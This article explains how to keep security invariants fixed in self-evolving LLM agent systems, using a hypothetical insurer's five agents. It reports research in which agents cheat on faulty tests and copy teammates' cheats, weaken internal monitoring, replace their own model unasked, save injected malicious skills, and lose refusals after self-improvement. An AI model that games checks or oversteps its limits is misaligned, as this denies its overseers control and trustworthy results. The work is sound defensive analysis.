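# Invariants in self-modifying systems: keeping security rules fixed while the rest evolves

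## What is an invariant in a system that changes itself?

An invariant is a statement about a system that is true at the start and stays true after every change the system may make. Computer scientists have used invariants for about half a century to prove programs correct, mostly programs whose code stays the same while their data change. Invariants are harder to prove for a self-modifying system because it changes the parts of itself that decide its later behaviour.

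Many recent self-modifying systems are self-evolving agents. An agent here is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser or a database. The harness is the software around the model that holds its prompts, memory, skills and tools and carries out its actions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent self-evolving when it modifies its own parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, to do better later. The change has to last, so following an instruction for only one task does not count.

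The owner of a system that changes itself may want to keep a few security rules fixed (who may see which data, what the agents may access outside the system, and how problems reach a person) and let everything else change.

### An insurer with five agents

Suppose an insurer runs its claims department with five agents. Intake receives claims, Assessor works out what each one is worth, Records keeps the files, Outreach writes to people outside the company, and Supervisor hands out the work. They may rewrite their prompts, build tools, merge, split and change who reports to whom. Three rules are fixed:

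- R1: Medical records never reach Outreach or any outside recipient.
- R2: Outside connections go only to two listed addresses.
- R3: Any payment above 5,000 euros waits for a named human, and any agent's alarm reaches a human within 30 minutes.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, gives the most useful scheme for listing what can change around these rules. It describes an agent, or a group of agents, at any moment by four parts, (Θ, M, T, W).

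| Part | What it holds | A change at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Θ, the model | Weights, and small add-on sets of weights | The agents switch to a model tuned on last year's claims |
| M, memory and context | Prompts, notes, past conversations, retrieved documents | Assessor notes that one garage pads its invoices |
| T, tools and skills | Callable programs, saved procedures | Records writes a script that summarises a whole file |
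| W, workflow and routing | Order of work, approvals, who talks to whom | Supervisor lets Intake pass small claims straight to Outreach |

Content also moves between the parts, and its influence depends on which part holds it. Chen and colleagues give the example of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. The same sentence becomes a preference when saved to memory, and as a workflow policy it can steer many later tasks.

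The W row has recently become much more fluid. In early multi-agent systems, designers set the roles and message routes by hand. *MANTA* (2026) describes a team of agents that monitors how it works together and reorganises mid-task when its current structure is failing. *CollabFlow* (2026) goes further by training the system to choose who talks to whom, and in what format, based on the results of its earlier choices. So a rule that depends on a particular team structure won't stay valid for long.

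Chen and colleagues also break the process of change into stages. The agent acts and receives feedback, a proposal mechanism turns the experience into candidate changes, a selection policy picks one or none, and an update operator commits any change selected. The selection policy takes an estimate of how useful the change is and, separately, the evidence that it is authorised. One success therefore shows that a change is useful but does not authorise its wider use.

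### The definition by induction

To say exactly what "stays true" means, treat the system as a state machine, which is in one state at a time and moves in single steps. Merz (2019), in *Formal specification and verification*, sets out the method as the computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed it. A statement I is an invariant if two things hold:

- Init ⇒ I: the statement is true in every possible starting state.
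- I ∧ Next ⇒ I′: if the statement is true now and the system takes any permitted step, the statement is true afterwards.

Here Next stands for any single permitted step, and I′ is the statement I evaluated in the state after that step. Together the two conditions ensure that I holds throughout runs of any length. If the statement ever failed, there would be a first step from a state where it was true to a state where it was false, and the second condition excludes every such step.

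Computer security adopted the same scheme early. The glossary of the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers, requires a formal security model to come with a proof that if a system starts secure and the model's assumptions hold, all its future states will be secure.

A rule can be true in every state the system has visited so far and still fail the second condition. Suppose Records has just saved a summary of a medical report in a folder that Outreach reads each morning. R1 is still true, since Outreach has received nothing, but it becomes false as soon as Outreach takes the ordinary step of reading the folder. The standard remedy, given in lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), is to strengthen the statement until every step preserves it. The insurer's stronger statement might be that no medical record, and nothing derived from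 one, sits anywhere that Outreach or an outsider can read. This statement implies R1, and it makes saving the summary in that folder the forbidden step, hours before any harm. Much of the work in fixing a rule goes into finding this stronger version.

If a model is small enough, a checker can also test an invariant by visiting every reachable state. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, did this for the core of an agent runtime called Antahkarana. The central invariant, that no action takes effect without a matching permission token from a control component, held in all 291 reachable states of the model. When Soni deliberately added a route around the control component, the checker found the shortest violation, which took four steps. These results cover only the simplified model, so Soni separately tests whether the running software matches it by replaying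 recorded runs through the model.

### Steps that change which steps are possible

Self-modification adds a second kind of step to Next. Let p be everything that evolves, (Θ, M, T, W), and let x be the facts the rules are about, such as who has received which file and which payments have gone out. An ordinary step changes x in a way that p allows. A modification step replaces p with p′ and leaves x unchanged.

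R1 to R3 concern only x, so a modification step can never break them immediately, and a test of the rules right after the change will pass. Any violation comes later, in an ordinary step that p would have ruled out but p′ allows.

Take a merger. Supervisor notices that Assessor and Outreach keep passing the same claims back and forth, and combines them into one agent. No file moves, and all three rules are still true. The next morning the merged agent opens a medical report in order to value a claim, as Assessor did every day, and the agent that writes to outsiders now has a medical record. (If the merged agent keeps the name Assessor, there is on a literal reading no Outreach left and half of R1 is empty. The rule has to attach to something that survives reorganisation, for instance whichever agent can send mail out of the company.)

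The insurer can make the induction work in two ways. It can add the condition "p allows no step that breaks R1" to the invariant and check that every new p meets it before that p runs. Or it can put a component outside p that blocks forbidden steps however p changes. The first option requires predicting behaviour from a program or, harder still, from a prompt. The outside component only has to inspect actions, but it can block only those that pass through it.

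Checking p has worked for real self-modifying code. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) proves the correctness of a program that writes machine code and then runs it. In one version, the program produces new code while the old code is already running. The proof treats the code as part of the state. Its invariant requires, among other things, that the machine code in memory be the right translation of the source program and that the processor be at the matching place in it. Each step preserves this invariant. But the source language has eight instructions, each with one known translation, so Myreen knew in advance what every piece of new code could look like. Nobody has such a list for the prompts and tools that a language model may write for itself.

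*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) examines self-modification without any such restriction. It considers programs that can read their own full source, simulate it, evaluate the result and output a modified successor. The paper proves that some finite chain of self-modifications leads from any such program to any target source code. Every part of the program can therefore change, including the part that does the modifying. A strict internal evaluator narrows the changes the program actually makes, but the program can also edit the choice of evaluator. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to sit outside everything the program can write to.

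The theorem is about which chains exist and doesn't cover how likely a system is to follow one. Zhang and colleagues also find no evidence that current language models meet their formal conditions. A much weaker point is enough for the insurer. If the agents have write access to the file that holds R1, then overwriting the file is a permitted step, and the second condition of the definition fails. Zhang and colleagues name human and institutional oversight as the only outside boundary currently available. This seems too strong, because an operating system that blocks write access to a file is also an outside boundary.

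### The rule, the mechanism and the parts that need trust

R2 shows the difference between a rule, the mechanism that enforces it, and what that mechanism depends on. The rule is the statement that outside connections go only to two listed addresses. The mechanism is whatever makes that statement true, such as a firewall that checks every outgoing connection against the list. The firewall in turn depends on several things: the operating system that sends all traffic through it, the file containing the two addresses, the account that can edit the file, and the administrator's care in entering the addresses.

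Security engineers call the combination of protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, the trusted computing base. The definition in the Orange Book's *Glossary* is nearly word for word the one that the US standards agency still gives, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*. The *Glossary* adds that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering correct settings. "Trusted" is no compliment. It marks the parts whose failure breaks the rule, which is why engineers want few of them. (The component that checks each protected action is a reference monitor, a classic idea in access control.)

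In a self-evolving agent, the trusted parts tend to be inside the system that evolves. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness, one of which covers sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs. The paper's definition puts only the final assessment, which scores the agent's work, beyond the reach of candidate revisions. This protects the measurement of performance but not, for example, a medical file. Wei and colleagues separately call for independent safeguards on what the agent may do at run time.

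*HarnessBank* (2026) divides the harness more cleanly, into an immutable kernel and a mutable surface that do not overlap. Its purpose is again fair comparison between versions, so the kernel holds code such as evaluation and bookkeeping. The same division would serve security if the kernel also held the permission checks. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the division for security from the start. It places four things outside the agents' reach: a register of every version of every agent, a ledger of what each version may still do, the accepted sources of evidence about new versions, and the broker that every protected action must pass through.

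One easy mistake is to write the rule only into a prompt, which makes the rule and its mechanism the same text in M, the part that changes most easily. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that agents easily get past plain-text security rules over long runs, and recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission boundaries strictly outside the part that changes. Another easy mistake is to protect the mechanism but not its data. If an agent can add a third line to the list of addresses, R2 no longer holds, even though the firewall still works correctly. Chen and colleagues note more generally that approval rules and rollback records are also stored state, and can become another part of the system that adapts.

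### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Lamport coined the terms, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made them precise. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A run can still satisfy a liveness property after any finite number of steps, because the good thing may happen later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

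R1, R2 and the payment half of R3 are safety properties. If the alarm half said only that "any alarm eventually reaches a human", it would be a liveness property, and a week of silence would not show a breach. Wayne points out in *Safety and Liveness* that in practice people treat "far too late" as "never". The 30-minute limit makes the alarm half a safety property too, because a log can show a breach at minute 31.

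The alarm rule, R3, still needs a different mechanism. A gate can uphold R1, R2 and the payment limit by refusing actions, and an insurer whose agents do nothing breaks none of these rules, but refusing actions cannot deliver an alarm. Zhu and Wang face the same asymmetry. Their safety guarantee holds through network failures of any length because the system can deny requests, while eventually activating a new version requires messages that arrive and storage that works. So the parts that must be trusted for R3 include the phone network and the person on duty.

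### Why only a few rules

The insurer could fix far more than three rules, but each one would limit how much the system could improve. Wei and colleagues report that the small model GPT-5.4-nano went from 29.89% to 77.58% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks, after an optimiser revised its harness and skills but not its weights. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 37.37% before any such revision. *MANTA* likewise beat teams with a static structure on five benchmarks. An insurer that freezes prompts, tools and routing gives up gains of this kind.

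More rules also mean more to check at every change. Soni keeps the standing invariants "deliberately few" so that a person, and where possible a program, can check whether a given change preserves them. Over six further releases of Antahkarana, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, while the invariants on actions did not change. This is one runtime, reported by its own designer, but it shows that a system can grow a lot while keeping a small fixed core.

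Deciding which rules belong in the core takes judgment. A reasonable test is whether the insurer could undo a breach. A rule against leaking medical records belongs there because a leaked record cannot be recalled, while rules for dividing up work can stay outside the core because the insurer can reverse a clumsy division the next week.

If nothing is fixed, security depends on what the evolution rewards. Gao and colleagues define the aim as finding the update strategy with the highest total utility over a series of tasks, where utility measures performance. That total doesn't account for who may read a file unless somebody includes it. If claims settle faster when Outreach can see the medical report, changes that let it see the report will score better, and selection will keep them. This can happen without an attacker or any malice from the agents. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in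 which agents became less safe after gathering experience only from harmless tasks.

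## What happens to safeguards when agents evolve without fixed limits?

In most experiments so far, safeguards get weaker, even when the agents have done only harmless work. Researchers usually let an agent improve itself on ordinary tasks and give it the same safety test before and after. The results point to three separate causes:

- Selection for task success: the system keeps whatever raises its score, including changes that make it less safe.
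- Attack: an outsider feeds the agent harmful material, and the agent saves it for later use.
- Misread instructions: the agent takes an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken a safeguard.

The remedies differ. A filter for hostile input can stop some attacks, but it does nothing about a bad habit that an agent picked up from its own successes. (Updates that are harmless one at a time can also do harm together, which is a further problem.)

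### Safety tests before and after self-improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to all four parts of an agent: model, memory, tools and workflow. They call failures caused by such changes "misevolution".

In a test of memory, SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and noting which strategies worked. It was then asked for malicious code with and without those notes in its context, using the same model weights. It refused almost every request without the notes but only about half with them, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

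The workflow test used AFlow, an optimiser that spent 20 rounds rearranging model calls to solve programming exercises better. In the winning arrangement, which looks harmless, three calls each write a solution and a final step combines them into one answer. The final step could favour the more detailed solution, which can be the more harmful one when the request is malicious. In one case, it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation.

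Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained on self-generated tasks. All of those tested for harmful answers or risky code became less safe. In two training runs of 200 steps, safety declined gradually. After its training, one agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The tool tests have no baseline, so their results are harder to interpret as erosion. Eight models each built a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar job that carried a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A separate test offered agents useful-looking software projects that contained hidden malicious code, so it tested an attack rather than a side effect of learning.

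| Part changed | What the test measured | Before | After | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (one small model) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools the agent made | Unsafe runs | No baseline | 65.5% | Not tested |
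| Tools from the internet | Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code (best model) | No baseline | 7.28% | 69.0% |

The model got a short round of safety training, the memory agent got a line telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and the final step of the workflow got an instruction to pay attention to safety. None of these simple repairs restored the original level of safety. A prompt to judge each downloaded project's safety first helped much more, but the best model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. Every repair except the safety training is text in a prompt, which later rounds of evolution can rewrite.

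An agent can also become unsafe soon after correctly passing a periodic test. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

### Why harmless experience makes agents less safe

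In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory test on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and their weights stayed fixed. All seven then carried out more of the harmful requests on all three safety tests, two of which covered web tasks and one household robots.

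Longer prompts can make models worse at many things, so Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. They found that the content of the experience, rather than its length, made the agents less safe. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the tasks with neither addition, 51% with the experience and 38% with the extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17%, 22% and 17%, respectively.

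Their explanation is that an agent learns how to act from records of finished tasks, but seldom learns when to stop. Retrieving more of these records made the agents less safe, although every record was harmless. But hand inspection showed that in some failures, the agent had mainly learned to format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously bungled. This accounted for 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on the household test. Part of the earlier safety was therefore due to incompetence, and any improvement would have removed it.

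Zhao and colleagues also let agents store their refusals of harmful tasks. This largely stopped the decline, but the agents then refused harmless work as well. An insurer using such agents would have fewer leaks but would turn away more honest claims. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of late 2026 is still unknown.

### The ratchet

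Selection can also leave a system with more tools and permissions than it needs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "capability ratchet", in which every later generation keeps a dangerous tool once it has entered an agent's library and proved useful.

The reasoning is easy to make precise. Let u(T) be the best score an agent can reach with a set of tools T. If the agent can ignore tools it does not need, a larger set never lowers that score:

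T ⊆ T′ implies u(T) ≤ u(T′)

Selecting on u alone may therefore favor adding a tool but never favor removing one. The same holds for permissions. Suppose a storm brings the insurer thousands of claims, and Outreach gets read access to the whole claims folder to answer policyholders faster. Settlement times improve. After the storm, withdrawing the access would not improve any measure the system uses, so the access stays.

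Lin and colleagues argue for the ratchet but don't measure it. Their experiments count how many attacks persist, not how sets of tools or permissions grow over generations. They also assume that unused tools have no drawbacks, although they themselves point out that each added skill slows an agent down and gives it more to search through. This creates some pressure to prune useless tools, but not dangerous tools that are useful. They go too far in calling the ratchet irreversible, since an owner can delete a tool or give a permission an expiry date, though someone has to do this because the selection process won't.

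### Habits that spread through a group

The habits of a group of agents can change without any change to its members' weights or tools. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed this in 17 experiments on cheating, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated.

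When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating without a planted example. In one experiment that began with an empty record, 33% of team members cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

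Rejecting the cheats helped only somewhat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The record still showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. At the insurer, agents may still learn a forbidden shortcut if it is blocked but left in a log that they all read.

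How far is this evolution? Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain evolutionary risk through variation, selection and inheritance. In Vaid's experiments a new behaviour appears and an acceptance label favours it, so the first two are there. Inheritance is weak:

- Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases if the conversation continued, against 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.
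- When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.
- In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments give strong evidence that a bad habit can spread through a team, but only weak evidence that it persists after the task ends. A permanent shared memory might carry the habit into later tasks, but Vaid leaves that question open.

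### Attacks that the agent saves

An attack on an ordinary agent usually ends with the session, but a self-evolving agent may write the attack into its own memory or tools. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save this as the team's standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a new machine, and the agent installs the script again.

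To test this, the researchers ran four agents with up to six methods of learning skills, for 21 combinations in all. Each run mixed nine malicious tasks with nine harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. They wiped everything between tasks except the library of saved skills, so any later harm had to come through the library. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

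The most useful result comes from a control. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In this set-up, then, attack explains most of the damage. (The split isn't the same everywhere. In two combinations that they studied more closely, harm was already 16.0% with no malicious tasks, and it rose to 35.3% after three.)

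This result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings because the two experiments ended with different kinds of requests. Zhao and colleagues gave agents harmless experience and then harmful requests, and found that the experience made the agents more willing to comply. Mao and colleagues ended with harmless requests, and agents rarely did harm on those unless earlier tasks had been malicious. For an insurer, learning from routine claims can make its agents easier to misuse, and one bad document can leave a trap in a saved skill.

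Mao and colleagues also checked each skill when the agent saved it and again when a later task retrieved it. On one agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but so did the share of harmless tasks completed, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, which kept a repaired skill only if it still worked on sample tasks, harm was 5.3% and completion was 52.0%.

Where a check is placed may matter more than how sophisticated it is. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on two popular open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes reviews its own conversations and turns them into executable skills, but it does not run its security scanner on skills made this way. All 40 attacks persisted. When the researchers sent the same attacks through the route that Hermes does scan, the scanner blocked only one. OpenClaw holds each new capability until a person approves it, and none of the 40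 got through. But Lin and colleagues counted an attack as blocked once it was waiting for approval, so they did not measure how many a busy person would approve.

### Misread instructions

An agent can also weaken a safeguard during a single job, without an attacker or a long process of selection. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken internal monitoring. The company said it was still testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. In a September 2026 test by the security company Irregular, an agent replaced its own model without being asked.

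A filter for hostile input does little when an agent misreads an instruction, because the instruction comes from a legitimate user and is harmless in itself. Clearer instructions may help, but nobody can list in advance every safeguard an instruction is not meant to affect. Removing the agent's ability to switch off the monitor works however the agent interprets the instruction.

### Must a closed society of agents lose its safety?

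Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a stronger claim than any of these experiments could support. They argue that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, stay completely isolated and remain safe. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.) The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Safety is closeness to a target distribution π*, which gives every possible output the probability it ought to have by human standards. If the agents' outputs in round t follow the distribution P_t, the distance is D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z) / P_t(z)), summed over all outputs z. It is zero when the two match.
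2. The society is isolated. Its next state depends only on its present state, and π* has no further influence after the start.
3. In each round, the agents train on N outputs that they have produced themselves.
4. If a kind of output, and everything similar to it, is missing from those N, training makes it rarer on average.

Isolation means that the agents' information about π* can never increase, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot regain lost detail. Under the other assumptions, that information can also be lost. An output with probability p is missing from a sample of N outputs with probability (1 − p)^N. Suppose Assessor declines to forward a medical report in one in 10,000 outputs, because the occasion seldom arises, and the agents train on 1,000 outputs per round. The refusal will be missing from about 90% of rounds. Each time it is missing, it tends to become rarer and therefore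 more likely to be missing from the next round.

This plausibly explains how a rarely used safeguard could fade, but it does not prove that safety must vanish. The isolation condition prevents the information about π* from growing but does not make it shrink. The shrinking comes from the fourth assumption, a guess about how training behaves. The formal result is only that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety, while the paper's summary calls safety under these conditions impossible.

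The measure of safety is also broader than most security rules. D rises if agents settle into a few safe outputs and stop producing other safe ones. Gong and colleagues caution that such a collapse is not necessarily a safety failure. An insurer whose agents send every claimant the same correct letter has broken none of R1 to R3.

Wang and colleagues also ran small societies of agents built on the model Qwen3-8B through 20 rounds of evolution. In the version that trained the model's weights, the average harmfulness of answers to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. This fits the prediction, but no society in the experiment had outside correction, so the result can't show that isolation was the cause. Their evidence from Moltbook consists of individual threads, such as one in which agents developed a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and they don't count how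 common such threads are.

If the owner adds a fixed check from outside, its effect depends on where it acts. One option is to filter what the agents learn from. If people write the filter to reflect human standards, and it removes forbidden outputs before each round of training, then π* influences every new state, so the isolation assumption fails and the argument no longer applies. Wang and colleagues propose such a verifier but do not test it. Safety could still drift in any respect that the filter doesn't cover.

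The other option is to leave the learning alone and check actions, as the firewall behind R2 does. The agents may then drift as the argument predicts and request forbidden connections more and more often, but none of those connections will open as long as every request passes through the firewall and no agent can change the firewall. R2 can survive a complete loss of good behaviour because it restricts what takes effect, not what agents tend to produce, which is what the argument is about.

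R1 is more exposed, because a check that has to recognise a medical record in a reworded summary will sometimes miss one. Suppose it misses one forbidden transfer in 1,000. If well-behaved agents attempt ten such transfers a year, the insurer can expect one leak per century. If drift raises the attempts to 2,000 a year, the same check can be expected to miss two a year.

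## How can access permissions stay fixed while tools and tasks change?

The firewall behind R2 is a reference monitor, a component that checks every protected action against a list of what each program may do. It works only if the agents cannot change or bypass it, which is harder to ensure when they write code.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson wrote about the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run any program. A self-evolving agent that has picked up an attacker's instructions is in much the same position as that user. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

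To be tamper-proof, the monitor, its list of addresses and its log must be kept where no agent-written code can reach them. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes how a programmer who gains control of an operating system can add to it, temporarily replace parts of it, or target the file of authorised users. An agent that can run its own programs has the same options.

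If every access must be checked, the system can't rely on checks built into its tools, because an agent can write a new tool without one. The check has to happen where the effect occurs, at the network connection or the file write, whatever code led there. Anderson adds that any code exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. His example is GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. The whole operating system therefore had to count as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

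The monitor also has to stay small while the agents' code grows. This is possible if it judges a few kinds of effect, such as "connects to address X", and ignores how each tool works. Attack tests cannot replace this kind of analysis. Anderson points out that when a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. (At the time, no such team was known to have failed.)

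### Capabilities, and why delegation may only narrow them

A monitor needs a record of who may do what. One form is a capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. Supervisor might hold a ticket for the whole claims folder and give Assessor a ticket for one claim.

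Passing on a capability may narrow it but never widen it. Otherwise, Outreach could get any permission it wanted by creating a helper, giving the helper that permission and telling it what to do. If every step narrows, then

P(helper) ⊆ P(Outreach) ⊆ P(Supervisor),

and the same holds for helpers of helpers, so creating more agents never adds to what the group may do.

Narrowing does not stop an agent from lending its authority by mistake. Suppose Intake may not read medical records and asks Records to attach a claimant's medical file to a message. Records uses its own valid ticket for the file, and so lends its authority to an agent that may not read it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should therefore check whose authority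 each tool call uses and for what task, not just whether the agent holds a credential.

### A ceiling that stays fixed

Narrowing limits a helper by reference to its parent, but something still has to limit the agent at the top, whose tools and tasks keep changing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a way to do this. They separate three things that are easy to confuse:

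- Competence is what the agent can work out or plan.
- Affordance is what actions its harness lets it attempt.
- Authority is what effects the surrounding system will actually permit.

Outreach gains competence when it learns to write clearer letters and affordance when it writes itself a web tool. Neither change gives it more authority, because the firewall still has the same two addresses on its list.

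However, the authority a task needs does change. It rises if a remote service replaces a local step, and falls if the reverse happens. It can also change while the agent stays the same, as when Outreach finishes drafting a letter and has to send it. A fixed grant will therefore be too small for some steps and too large for many others. The system cannot grant whatever the agent requests, because an attacker who has corrupted the agent's memory can also corrupt its requests.

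Zhang and Zhang's solution is a grant that fixes three things when the user issues it:

- the effect ceiling B, the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under this grant;
- the initial active authority P₀, which lies inside B;
- the transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change to the agent or its task that the grant can survive.

From then on, the active authority P can move. The system may propose a smaller P at any time. Any other change, including a swap of one permission for another, needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies. Whatever the system proposes, the monitor then cuts it down to what lies inside the ceiling:

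P = P(proposed) ∩ B

Zhang and Zhang call this step the clamp. Only a new grant from the user can replace B. Before each protected action, the monitor checks that every change since the grant began belongs to the envelope, and that the effects requested lie inside P. (A grant may also limit the number of actions, or tie them to a goal or a phase of the task.)

### Outreach asks for a third address

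The two addresses in R2 are a₁ and a₂. For outside connections, suppose Outreach's grant has the ceiling B = {a₁, a₂} and starts with P = {a₁}. Its envelope allows new notes, new prompts and new tools that run inside its sandbox. Outreach then writes a web tool for looking up repair prices at a third address, a₃.

1. The monitor records the change as a new tool. The envelope allows new tools, so the grant survives.
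2. The system proposes P = {a₁, a₂, a₃} so that the tool can use all three addresses. This is an expansion, which the grant allows only after 100 letters without a complaint. Outreach has sent them.
3. The monitor applies the clamp: {a₁, a₂, a₃} ∩ {a₁, a₂} = {a₁, a₂}.
4. The tool tries to connect to a₃, which is not in P, and the monitor refuses.

Outreach keeps its new tool and has gained a₂, but the price lookup fails. If the insurer wants the lookup to work, a person has to change R2 and issue a new grant.

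Suppose the insurer moves Outreach to a model from a different provider. Outreach's next action is a routine letter through a₁, which is inside both P and B. The monitor still suspends the grant, because the envelope does not include a change of provider. The ceiling limits where letters go but not what they contain, and the owner approved the grant based on how the old model behaved.

Deciding how much change the envelope should allow is difficult. A grant tied to an exact copy of the agent would lapse after any change, even when Outreach saved a note. If the grant were tied to the agent's list of tools instead, it would remain valid despite a new model, a new standing instruction or the move from drafting to sending. Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change to watch for.

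| Class of change | Example at the insurer | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | Outreach gets a new model or rewrites its prompt | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
| Capability | Outreach writes a web tool | Work out the active authority again |
| Delegation | Supervisor creates a helper for one claim | Narrow the helper's authority to that claim |
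| Task or phase | A letter moves from drafting to sending | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
| Trust context | Text from a claimant's email becomes a saved instruction | Record where it came from, and review it before any high-impact action |
| Enforcement | Somebody changes the sandbox, the log or the approval rule | Stop, and accept the change only from outside the system |

The classes overlap. For instance, saving an email as an instruction changes both the trust context and the control state. A change in the enforcement class may weaken the mechanism that made the grant safe, even if the required effects stay the same.

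Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often an envelope would suspend harmless work. The monitor also cannot act on a change it has not detected, and a provider can update a model without telling its customers.

### The non-amplification theorem

The theorem states that no sequence of changes to an agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that the monitor has verified as the request behind an action a. Let Eff(S, a) be the effects that a really has when the system is in state S. The two can differ, because a tool may do more than its name suggests. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

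- Complete mediation: every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
- Sound requests: Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), so no action does more than the monitor checked.
- Containment: all active authority, including that of helpers, lies inside a ceiling that a user issued.
- Monitor integrity: the agents cannot alter the monitor.

To prove it, take any protected effect e that occurs during a run.

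1. By complete mediation, the monitor admitted some action a, in some state S, that produced e. So e ∈ Eff(S, a).
2. Requests are sound, so e ∈ Req(a).
3. The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) ⊆ P. No agent has altered the monitor, so it really applied this test, and e ∈ P.
4. By containment, P ⊆ B for some ceiling B that a user issued. So e ∈ B.

The clamp in step 4 keeps an agent that works directly under a grant within B, because an intersection with B is always a subset of B. Each delegation gives a helper a subset of the authority of the agent above it, so the helper stays within a user's ceiling after any finite number of delegations.

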